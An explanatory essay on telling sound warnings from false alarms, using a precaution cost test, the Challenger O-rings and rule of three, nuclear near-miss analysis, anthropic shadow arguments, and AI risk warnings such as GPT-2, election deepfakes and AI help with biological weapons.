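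British researchers had also given the virus to six volunteers, and four developed only minor symptoms. The researchers concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely and mass vaccination unnecessary. They were right about the pandemic, but six people were too few to show that the virus was mild. Even if it made a third of infected people seriously ill, there would be a 9% chance that all six volunteers would avoid serious illness. A study in monkeys also found mild disease. Together with what happened at Fort Dix, this evidence suggests that the virus was much less dangerous than officials feared, though it does not rule out luck.

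Other sceptics had weaker reasons. The Health Research Group, founded by the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, said that everyone was being too alarmist and hinted at a plot to waste taxpayers' money, but such a plot would not have made the virus less dangerous.

### When is a precaution worth its cost?

The officials' decision could have been reasonable even though the pandemic never came. People buy smoke alarms without expecting a fire, and the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* compares precautionary regulation to insurance for the same reason. A simple test of whether a precaution is worth buying uses four numbers:

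- *C* is the cost of the precaution.
- *p* is the chance that the harm will happen if nobody acts.
- *L* is the loss if it does happen.
- *e* is the share of that expected loss which the precaution prevents.

The precaution pays, on average, when

*C* < *pLe*

Suppose a precaution costs 1, the loss would be 100, the chance of harm is 5% and the precaution prevents 80% of it. Then *pLe* = 0.05 × 100 × 0.8 = 4, so acting saves 4 for a cost of 1. For 100 independent warnings like this one, the average results would be:

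| Response | Cost of precautions | Harms that occur | Loss from harms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore all 100 | 0 | 5 | 500 | 500 |
| Act on all 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 200 |

Even if everyone ignored all the warnings, no harm would follow 95 of them. A person who dismissed every warning would usually seem to have good judgement, but would lose 300 more than someone who acted on them all.

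The test does not depend on why those 95 harms did not occur. *p* is the *hq* of the earlier dam calculation, the chance that the hazard is real multiplied by the chance that a real hazard would cause the harm. If only 5% of the hazards were real but each was certain to cause harm, the other 95 warnings would be false alarms. If all the hazards were real but each had a 5% chance of causing harm, none of the warnings would be false, and people who ignored them would usually be lucky. The precaution is worth four times its cost in both cases.

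The swine flu vaccination programme had a budget of $137 million. The 1968 pandemic had cost the United States about $3.9 billion, and the 1957 pandemic about $7 billion. If vaccination would have prevented half of a similar loss, the programme was worth its budget as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 7% based on the 1968 figure, or 4% based on the 1957 figure. Compensation and legal expenses eventually raised the total to around $225 million, which raises those thresholds to about 12% and 6%. Nobody could calculate the real probability in March 1976, but scientists knew of no new flu strain that had appeared without a major epidemic, so an estimate above 12% was reasonable.

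By October the numbers in the same calculation had changed. Eight months had passed without another known outbreak, so a pandemic was less likely. The government had already paid for much of the programme, and the money it could not recover was no longer a reason to stop. The decision now depended on whether giving the vaccine would do more good than harm. A person could therefore reasonably have supported making the vaccine in March and opposed giving it to everyone in October.

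### Objections to the cost test

People often don't know *p*, which is the most obvious difficulty. Steel describes scientific uncertainty as the lack of a model whose predictions have held up well in practice, and such a model will rarely exist for a warning about something new. However, people can instead ask how large *p* would have to be for the precaution to be worth taking. In the numerical example, it is worth taking if *p* is above 1 ÷ (100 × 0.8), or 1.25%. Two experts who put the chance at 3% and 20% can therefore agree to act.

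If the experts are on opposite sides of the threshold, it may be better to wait. Suppose they are evenly split between 5% and 0.1%. The average is 2.55%, so acting now saves 2.04 at a cost of 1, a net gain of 1.04. A quick study that showed who was right would let people act only if the probability was 5%, for an average gain of 1.5. Waiting is better as long as the cost of the study plus any harm during the delay is less than 0.46. This was the appeal of stockpiling flu vaccine, but it was a much worse argument for delaying limits on CFCs, which stay in the air for decades.

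Very large losses cause a different problem, because a warner could justify almost any precaution by describing a big enough catastrophe. If *L* is a million instead of 100, the precaution is worth taking even when the chance of harm is about one in 800,000. Steel's favoured version of the precautionary principle partly avoids this by requiring a scientifically plausible way for the activity to cause a catastrophe. But according to the review of his *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Steel never makes clear what counts as a catastrophe.

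The test should also count any harm the precaution causes as part of *C*. Some people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome after being vaccinated against a flu epidemic that never came. Refusing a technology also means losing its benefits. US Department of Agriculture estimates suggested that irradiating a tenth of the country's poultry could save up to $50 million a year by preventing food poisoning. But better hygiene might prevent many of the same illnesses, so not all of that saving counts as a loss from restricting irradiation.

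Steel argued that people who study the side effects of regulation usually look only for bad ones. The Notre Dame reviewer replied that this criticizes the people, not the method, which could also count good ones. The swine flu programme, for instance, led to a national disease monitoring system and more research on Guillain-Barré syndrome.

Analysts can count caution twice. The same reviewer worried that, under Steel's approach, scientists would lean towards finding a technology harmful, and regulators would then judge those findings by a rule that also favoured precaution. In the cost test, this would mean using a deliberately high estimate of *p* and then demanding extra protection in case *p* was too low. Cox similarly objects to treating cautious assumptions as facts. Analysts can avoid this double counting by giving their most honest estimate of *p* and stating separately how much extra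 they would pay for safety.

Paying extra can be sensible, because the test is based only on averages. Boyer compares a certain loss of $1 with an even chance of winning or losing $1,000. The gamble is better on average, but someone who could not afford to lose $1,000 might sensibly refuse it. Similarly, a town that could not recover from a flood may have good reason to pay more than *pLe* for a new gate.

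A precaution can also pass the test even when a cheaper one would be better. Suppose the full precaution in the example costs 1 and saves 4, while a simpler one costs 0.2 and saves 3.5. The full precaution leaves people better off by 3, and the simpler one by 3.3. So someone who dismisses the call for the full precaution can be right even if the hazard is real and the warner estimated its probability correctly.

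## How can safety be told from luck?

People can dismiss a sound warning, take no precautions and still escape harm for years. Mitigation can't explain their escape, so either the hazard was small or they were lucky. Each year without harm makes it more likely that the hazard was small, but how much more likely depends on how often conditions arose that could have led to disaster, and how close they came to causing one.

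### The space shuttle

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights, and in July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, who worked for the boosters' manufacturer, warned in a memo that a failed joint could kill people. NASA kept flying, and the next five flights returned safely, bringing the total to 24 without a loss. Until the accident, anyone who judged the memo by results would have thought it alarmist.

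*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident, describes how NASA came to treat past success as proof of safety. Officials often accepted a known flaw because an earlier shuttle had flown with it and returned. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort before the next.

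On one shuttle flight, hot gas had eaten a third of the way through an O-ring's radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when someone cut it a full radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman replied that if a crack runs a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not meant to crack. The O-rings were not meant to erode either. Nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight, so nobody could rule out damage three times as deep on the next one.

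Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Engineers also disagreed with each other. NASA's engineers estimated a 1 in 300 chance of main engine failure, while the manufacturer's engineers estimated 1 in 10,000.

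Feynman preferred to start from the history of other rockets. Of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rocket flights, 121 had failed, about 4%. Leaving out the early flights of new designs might bring this down to 2%, and special care might bring it a little below 1%. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew, and that a crewed vehicle's probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

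### The rule of three

Suppose each flight has the same chance *p* of ending in disaster, and the result of one flight does not affect another. The chance that *n* flights in a row succeed is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest risk that is reasonably consistent with a perfect record, statisticians usually look for the value of *p* that would give such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

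*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

When *p* is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So *np* is about 3, and the upper bound is about 3/*n*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet had a disaster with a procedure. They gave the rule for more than 30 cases, because with fewer cases the bound it gives is slightly too high.

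| Trials without a failure | 3/*n* | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 24 | 12.5% | 11.7% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.001% |

After 24 safe flights, then, the risk could still have been as high as 11.7%, or about one flight in nine. To support the managers' figure with flights alone, NASA would have needed about 300,000 safe flights in a row, which would take more than 800 years at one launch a day.

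The 24 flights also did little to show whether the managers or the engineers were right. If the risk was 1 in 100, there was still a 79% chance that all 24 would succeed. Someone who began with equal confidence in the two figures should have been only 56% confident in the managers' figure after those flights. The loss of Challenger on the 25th flight would have cut that to about 0.1%. The shuttles had flown 135 missions and lost two, or about one in 68, by the time they retired in 2011.

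The rule of three works only if the risk stays the same, and for the shuttle it did not. The coldest launch before Challenger's was at about 53°F (12°C). The four coldest launches all had damaged O-rings, but only three of the others did. On the morning of Challenger's launch, the air was just above freezing. Boisjoly and other engineers had argued the night before that it was too cold to launch, but managers overruled them. None of the 24 earlier flights had tested the O-rings in such cold, so even the 11.7% bound did not apply to Challenger's launch.

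Risk can also fall as people fix faults. The shuttle's main engines failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with 13 of the failures in the first half of that time and only three in the second. The average over the whole period would have overstated the danger of later flights.

Trials also aren't always independent. Suppose the town keeps its old spillway gate and the dam holds through a single ten-year drought. Those years are closer to one trial than ten, and one success rules out only failure rates above 95%.

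Even when its assumptions hold, the rule gives an upper limit, not a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should combine the clean record with everything else they know, as Feynman did with data from other rockets, and warns that deliberately cautious bounds can backfire in later calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* argues that the caution compounds when people combine several risks. For example, if a machine with ten vital parts runs 300 times without a failure, the rule gives a bound of 1% for each part. Adding these gives 10% for the machine, although the same 300 runs show that the machine's risk is probably below 1%.

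### What near misses add

Counting all 24 flights as successes ignores the damaged O-rings, which were the best evidence that something was wrong. The experiments with NASA staff showed that people often find near misses reassuring. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has a procedure that makes this mistake harder. The NRC estimates and publishes the probability that an event would have led to core damage, meaning serious damage to the reactor's fuel.

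The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) traces the programme to a 1978 review and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The regulator counts two kinds of event as "precursors". One is a disturbance, such as a loss of outside power, after which the chance of core damage was at least one in a million. (The threshold is higher at some plants, to screen out routine shutdowns.) The other is a fault, such as a broken pump, that raised the chance of core damage by at least one in a million while it lasted, even if the pump was never needed. The regulator calls either kind "significant" and reports it to Congress if the chance or increase was at least one in 1,000.

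To calculate the probability of core damage, analysts start with a computer model of the plant that contains the failure rates of its equipment and the error rates of its operators. They set the probability of whatever went wrong to 1 and leave the rest unchanged, so a generator that started without trouble keeps its ordinary chance of failing. The model then adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of further failures that would have led to core damage.

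For example, on 10 August 2020, a storm in Iowa with winds that may have reached 130 miles per hour damaged all six power lines supplying the Duane Arnold nuclear plant. The reactor shut down, and two diesel generators powered the safety equipment for about 25 hours. Debris clogged a strainer on one generator's cooling water, and operators bypassed the strainer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Duane Arnold Energy Center Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds* (2021) put the chance of core damage at 1 in 1,250, with a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. The most likely route to core damage, which made up 35% of that chance, was the failure of both generators and both main emergency cooling pumps.

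The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. If the model had not counted the portable pumps and generators that American plants bought after the Fukushima disaster, the probability would have been about ten times higher. Doubling the assumed chance that the generator with the clogged strainer would stop running raised the probability by 89%. But the assumptions are at least written down, so the plant's owner and other engineers can challenge them.

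Adding up these probabilities gives an estimate of how many accidents to expect, even from years without one. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that disabled much of the safety equipment. The regulator later estimated that the fire had a 40% chance of causing core damage, and that a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California had a 30% chance. Those two events alone add up to 0.7 expected cases of core damage, although neither caused any.

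A less alarming precursor was a better guide to the next accident. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio while the reactor was at low power, and operators noticed in time. Bert Dunn, an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer, warned colleagues that operators elsewhere might respond to the same fault by turning off the emergency cooling too soon. The company had not passed on Dunn's advice by March 1979, when a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

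### Did the defences work?

Near misses can also be reassuring for good reasons. In a presentation on the storm, NRC's *Duane Arnold Energy Center Loss of Offsite Power Due to Derecho* (2021), the plant's managers said that it "operated as designed" and that public safety was never affected. Nuclear plants have diesel generators because storms bring down power lines. On this view, the storm was a successful test of the plant's defences.

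This does not contradict the regulator's figure, because a plant can work as designed and still have had a 1 in 1,250 chance of core damage. The managers described what happened, and the regulator estimated how likely a worse outcome had been. The regulator also agreed that the backup equipment had made a large difference, and NRC staff shared the lessons with other plants.

The case for safety rather than luck is strongest when a defence built to stop the harm did so, working within its limits and with other defences still in reserve. Duane Arnold meets most of these conditions. Its generators worked and it never needed its portable equipment, though the clogged strainer left less margin than the plant's designers intended.

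Davis-Besse fails the same test. In 2002 workers found that leaking coolant had corroded a hole through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, meant to resist corrosion rather than hold back pressure, had kept the coolant in. NRC's *Davis-Besse Cracking of Control Rod Drive Mechanism Nozzles* (2005) estimated that this and other faults had raised the chance of core damage by 6 in 1,000, more than seven times the figure for the Iowa storm, though the storm was far more dramatic. The shuttle's O-rings also fail the test, because partly eroded rubber was never meant to be the last barrier.

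Counting near misses is a poor way to measure danger. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period of the programme, but two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. A falling count can also mean that people have stopped looking for near misses or reporting them. Feynman considered the group that checked the space shuttle's software a good model. It treated any error found in its final tests as very serious and investigated the cause, even though the error had harmed nobody.

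### No nuclear war since 1945

People have warned of nuclear war since the first bombs, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If each of the 81 years since then counts as one trial, the upper bound on the risk is 3.6% a year. At that rate, a nuclear war within the next 20 years would be slightly more likely than not. But the record fits a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year even better. The years also differed greatly. The Soviet Union had no bomb until 1949, and the risk during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was surely far higher than in an ordinary year.

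Close calls ought to help tell safety from luck, as they do for reactors. One of the best known happened just after midnight on 26 September 1983, when Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Tensions were high because Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles, and that the satellite system was new and unreliable. But he admitted he had been only about half sure. Investigators concluded that sunlight on high clouds had set off the alarm.

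People disagree about how close this came to war. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said neither country would have used nuclear weapons on the evidence of a single system, and that ground radars and other sources would have had to confirm an attack. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, thought the Soviet leadership was so ready to expect an attack that a false alarm could hardly have come at a more dangerous time.

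The method used for reactors shows where they disagree. Suppose there was a 50% chance that another officer in Petrov's place would have reported a real attack. If the leaders would then have had a 1% chance of launching before the radars could correct the mistake, the alarm had a 1 in 200 chance of starting a war. If they would have had a 20% chance, it was 1 in 10. Engineers can test a diesel generator hundreds of times to measure how often it fails, but nobody can test a frightened government that way. It is a bad sign that the satellites failed in a way their designers had not expected. The duty officer and the radars were there to catch such errors, which is reassuring, but because Petrov stopped the alarm early, nobody learned whether the later checks would have worked.

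A long series of close calls without a war is some evidence that the checks work. If there had been 20 alarms as serious as Petrov's, and each had a 50% chance of starting a war, the chance of getting through them all would be about one in a million. But if each had a 10% chance, the chance of getting through them all would be 12%, so avoiding war would not be very surprising. The series would therefore rule out the most alarming estimates of how close we came, but not some that are still very frightening.

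### Warnings of human extinction

If a warning of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it. So every such warning whose date has passed will look like a failure to anyone able to check, no matter how dangerous the world was.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that this makes people underestimate the risk of the worst catastrophes. Suppose there are 100 planets like Earth, and each has a 50% chance of a huge volcanic eruption that its people have only a 10% chance of surviving. On average, 50 planets have no eruption, and five of the other 50 have survivors. Of the 55 planets where anyone is left to study the past, only five, or 9%, have had an eruption. People who estimate the risk from such histories will get 9% when the true figure is 50%, so they will be too low by a factor of 5.5. In general, if the chance of the catastrophe is *c*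 and the chance of surviving it is *s*, the share of surviving planets with a catastrophe in their past is

*cs* ÷ (1 − *c* + *cs*)

This share approaches zero as *s* does, however large *c* is. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that history can give us no confidence in any estimate of a risk that would certainly have killed everyone. They were thinking mainly of natural hazards, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, whose frequency scientists estimate partly from traces on Earth.

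Critics accept that we could not have seen such a catastrophe in our past but deny that this biases our estimates. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), Teruji Thomas argues that this limit on what we can observe does not work like survivorship bias. In a 2022 forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, Toby Crisford concludes that simply estimating the risk from past frequencies is probably fine, but allows a high chance of having missed something.

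Suppose now that the catastrophe always kills everyone on a planet, and that we think the risk is equally likely to be 50% or 1%. About 50 of the 100 planets will have survivors if the risk is 50%, and about 99 will if it is 1%. Earth was therefore about twice as likely to survive if the risk was low, so its survival lowers the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 34%. We would get the same result by ignoring the selection effect. Someone who accepts the shadow argument would keep the odds even, because all survivors see a clean history whatever the risk, but that fails to count Earth's survival as evidence.

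The disagreement is therefore about whether our own survival counts as evidence. A thought experiment by the philosopher John Leslie suggests that it does. If 50 marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss, the prisoner could not have observed anything else, but should still suspect that they missed on purpose. A defender of the shadow can answer that there would be some survivors whether the risk was high or low, and that we should reason as if we were picked at random from among them. Philosophers have not settled which reasoning is right, but the critics' reasoning fits better with how people treat surprising survival elsewhere.

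If the critics are right, the rule of three applies to extinction too. Our species has lasted about 300,000 years, so the natural risk of extinction is probably below 1 in 100,000 a year. Turchin (2022) accepts the anthropic shadow but thinks its effect is limited. *A Pin and a Balloon* estimates that it shortens the Earth's likely habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100 in most plausible cases, which still leaves at least millions of years. But Turchin worries that we may live on a planet where a catastrophe is overdue and a small human action could set it off.

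Scientists can partly avoid the dispute by using evidence that does not depend on Earth's survival. Astronomers can count the asteroids that cross Earth's orbit, whatever has hit Earth in the past. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, used the ages of planets. If planet-destroying catastrophes were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before many had been destroyed. Earth formed fairly late, and from this they calculated that such catastrophes probably strike a planet less than once in a billion years.

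None of these bounds covers hazards that people have created recently. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and newer technologies have even shorter records. Selection is also not an excuse for every failed prophecy. Someone who gave a 90% chance of extinction by 2000 would have expected many warning signs and smaller disasters first, which people would have survived to see.

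## Which AI warnings have been called false alarms, and were they?

At a conference in December 2024, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose said that campaigners for AI safety had a "crying wolf problem". He said people were starting to discount the warnings because companies kept releasing AI systthat did not end the world. The venture capitalist Sarah Guo told the same panel that such fears are typical of new technology, and that people had once thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world.

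If Guo is right, alarm about AI deserves little weight whatever the warners say, because people always panic. Roose was talking about particular warnings, which we can check. He was also describing a loss of trust, which could happen even if none of the warnings were false.

### Earlier panics

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI, looked for evidence of the panics Guo had mentioned. Victorian doctors did speculate that the motion of trains could drive passengers insane, and New Yorkers feared overhead electric wires after several fatal accidents. But the contributor found no credible person who expected trains or electricity to end the world. This refutes Guo's literal claim, but not the weaker claim that people often exaggerate the dangers of new technology.

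CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* calls fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. Its examples include a magazine's statement in 1964 that the world had entered an age of famine, and a claim in the early 1970s that the Earth, which now has 8 billion people, could not sustain 4 billion. But plant breeders responded to the fear of famine by developing wheat and rice with much higher yields, which is at least part of the reason the famines did not come.

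*Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026) collects failed predictions about war. After the First World War, a British prime minister said the next one would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was heading for nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it. Mueller sees the fear of AI as the successor to these fears and to later ones about Japan, China and terrorism.

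The prime minister's prediction is a strange example of a false alarm, because although armies hardly used poison gas in the Second World War and European civilisation survived, the war killed tens of millions of people and ruined many of the continent's cities. Morgenthau was wrong that nothing could be done, but the lack of a nuclear war doesn't show how likely one was. Mueller agrees with a *New York Times* editorial that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to". If so, restraint may be one reason the predicted wars did not happen, and the warnings may have encouraged that restraint.

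Mueller has a stronger complaint about probabilities. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade. If we are still here in 2036, Mueller writes, the alarmists can claim to have been "90 percent right". Survival would indeed barely test Coxon's figure. If a sceptic puts the chance at one in 1,000 and we start equally confident in both estimates, ten years of survival would still leave us 47% confident in Coxon's. But when forecasters give probabilities for many events, others can score their accuracy.

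Three other titles compare AI with the year 2000 computer problem: *The AI Scare Is Y2K on Steroids* (Willies, 2026), *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID* (Strom, 2026), and *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective* (Smith, 2026). Willies accepts that the Y2K bug was real but complains that fear of it caused a spending frenzy. That is close to what the evidence shows, since tests supported the warnings about business software but not those about embedded chips. The comparison is less useful for judging AI. Engineers could find Y2K failures by setting a computer's clock forward, and they knew how to repair them, but nobody can run a future AI system today to find out whether it is dangerous.

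### The search for failed predictions

The Effective Altruism Forum writer also tested the accusation that AI safety campaigners had made specific predictions that proved false. None of the critics the writer examined had cited such a prediction. The writer then asked on Twitter for failed predictions of AI catastrophe and received none specific enough to count.

This was a weak search. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, many of them followers who already shared the writer's concerns, and the writer alone decided which replies qualified. The result is some evidence that clear failures were not easy to find, but it doesn't show how many there were. The count depends on who looked and what they accepted, as it does for the four false alarms among 88 alleged cases.

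Many of the complaints were about calls for precaution. In 2023, for example, a non-profit called The Future Society proposed strict rules for AI models trained with as few as 10²³ calculations, although companies had already released models trained with more. The writer thought the threshold was a mistake but not a failed prediction, because an organisation can ask for a model to be tested without expecting it to cause a disaster. This distinction is fair, but expensive rules are worth having only if the danger is likely or large enough, so someone who keeps demanding them for harmless systems is probably overestimating the danger.

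Critics can also mistake the date of a prediction. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) discusses *AI 2027*, a scenario that Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. Pinker mentions that 2027 was the authors' single most likely year and was about six weeks away. But in the passage Pinker quotes, AI kills humanity in mid-2030, and the authors' median dates were later than 2027. Human survival into January 2028 therefore won't refute even the scenario's most pessimistic ending. Pinker also points out that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three without giving a date. This is a better criticism, since nobody can say when such a forecast has failed.

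Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes their predictions less reliable. But forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt arranged for forecasters to predict how well AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. They expected a score of about 13%, and the best model scored 50%. A poor forecasting record is therefore a reason to be less certain about AI, though not necessarily less worried.

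Critics can reject one AI warning and accept others. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, dismissed the idea that humanity might be gone by 2030. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) also says that AI is already doing harm and that many of its risks are real.

### Is early caution the same as a false alarm?

In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Alexander imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor advises against taking 100 milligrams because nobody knows if it is safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 and 500 milligrams. The patient, now convinced the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. Alexander argues that warning that a dose might be dangerous is not a failed prediction each time the dose turns out to be safe. He applies this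 to SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for very large AI models. Critics of the bill said that people had also worried about smaller models, which had been harmless.

The argument works much better for people who gave low probabilities than for people who gave high ones. Suppose one person thinks each new generation of AI has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, another thinks 30%, and a sceptic thinks zero. If ten generations pass without a catastrophe, someone who began with equal confidence in the sceptic and the 2% estimate should still be 45% confident in the 2% estimate. If they had instead been choosing between the sceptic and the 30% estimate, they should now be less than 3% confident in the 30% estimate. Alexander accepts this, and says people should quickly lose trust in anyone who keeps giving high probabilities to things that don't happen.

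It also matters whether the danger is growing. Alexander contrasts the drug with a pundit who says before every election that the winners will abolish democracy. A drug becomes more dangerous as the dose rises, but there is no reason to think a coup becomes more likely with each election. He thinks AI is like the drug, because it would be surprising if AI never became able to hack important systems or help terrorists. He seems right about AI's abilities, but the likelihood of catastrophe also depends on defences, which can improve at the same time. And the doctor who warned about every dose didn't know which one would kill, so the patient's death doesn't show special foresight.

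The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes a related danger in *The Lemoine Effect*. *The Lemoine Effect* is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer ridiculed for claiming that one of the company's AI systems was sentient. It proposes that the most easily alarmed person always raises an alarm about AI too early, and that others rightly dismiss it but then keep dismissing it after the technology has improved.

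False alarms could make people stop listening to warnings, but they don't always. Research on tornado and hurricane warnings suggests that a few false alarms often have little effect on whether people listen. Public concern about AI has also revived after earlier warnings came to nothing, most recently in September 2026. If the effect is real, warners should be more careful about when they raise an alarm, and critics should check whether the facts have changed since they last dismissed one.

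### Four warnings

| Warning | Who gave it | Period named | What people did | What followed | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 could mass-produce fake news, abuse and spam | OpenAI, February 2019 | None | OpenAI released it in stages | Little known misuse | The model was not very dangerous |
| AI would flood elections with misinformation | Oren Etzioni and others, from late 2023 | 2024 | Governments and companies restricted deceptive fakes | Some fakes, but no known change in a national result | The hazard was real but much smaller than feared |
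| AI could help many more people make biological weapons | Dario Amodei, July 2023 | Two to three years | AI companies added safeguards | No known large attack | Unresolved |
| A major cyberattack using AI is coming | AI industry insiders, October 2026 | 6 to 12 months | Companies called for stronger defences | Smaller attacks so far | Unresolved until October 2027 |

### GPT-2

GPT-2 was an early language model that continued any text a user gave it. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only a version with less than a tenth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). OpenAI warned that people could use the full version to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse and spam. It did not say when this misuse might happen or how likely it was, and it said it was not sure that withholding the model was the right decision. News reports reduced this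 to a claim that the model was "too dangerous to release".

OpenAI published larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019. It released the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two recent Brown University graduates had already put a copy of similar size online, using about $50,000 worth of computing.

After the full release of GPT-2 in November 2019, anyone could run it without safeguards, and no wave of fake news or spam is known to have followed. Some misuse could have gone unnoticed, because spam isn't labeled with what wrote it. But the delay before the full release can't explain why so little harm followed once it ended, so people who thought GPT-2 was not very dangerous were right.

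OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 concerned fake news and spam, not extinction, so it would be wrong to cite it as a failed prediction of doom. The hazard was real for later models. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert influence campaigns that used its newer models, though none seemed to have gained a large audience by using them. The main drawback of the precaution was that researchers waited nine months for the full GPT-2 model.

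### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

More than 60 countries were due to hold national elections in 2024. In December 2023 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni told the Associated Press that he expected a "tsunami of misinformation", though he said he could not prove it and hoped to be wrong. In January 2024, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Many of these fears concerned deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio and video made with AI.

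An early case seemed to confirm the fears. In January 2024 thousands of people in New Hampshire received phone calls in which a copy of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. US regulators declared such calls illegal and fined the political consultant behind them $6 million. Twenty technology companies promised to combat deceptive AI content about elections. OpenAI later said that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the American candidates in the month before the November election.

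The predicted tsunami of AI misinformation did not arrive. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 political deepfakes from that year's elections. Half were not meant to deceive, and most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to imitate without AI, such as by ordinary editing or hiring an actor. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated during major elections. Meta had an interest in a low figure, and fact-checkers can miss good fakes, but the result is consistent with the Princeton study.

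The refusals probably stopped some fakes, but people could already download image generators and voice-copying tools without such restrictions, and those did not produce a flood either. Misleading people with old photographs and false captions was already easy, so AI added less than the warners expected. The evidence suggests that the hazard was real but much smaller than claimed, and that mitigation helped somewhat. It covers only one year's elections and doesn't measure other harms, such as fake sexual images of politicians.

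### Help with biological weapons

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate committee that within two to three years AI could supply the missing steps needed to make biological weapons. He called this a substantial risk if nobody put suitable safeguards in place, so the warning was conditional. He was also describing what AI could help people do, not predicting an attack.

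Early evidence was reassuring. In January 2024 RAND reported that teams with a language model had not written significantly better attack plans than teams with only the internet. By May 2025 the results were more worrying. In a small Anthropic trial, people who planned how to acquire biological weapons scored 63% on average with Claude Opus 4 and 25% with only the internet. Anthropic then activated stronger safeguards for that model, including filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and tighter security against theft. It said it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but could no longer rule it out. The safeguards were a precaution, so evidence that the model was harmless would not mean that Anthropic had made a failed prediction.

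Planning an attack is different from doing the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent up to eight weeks on laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

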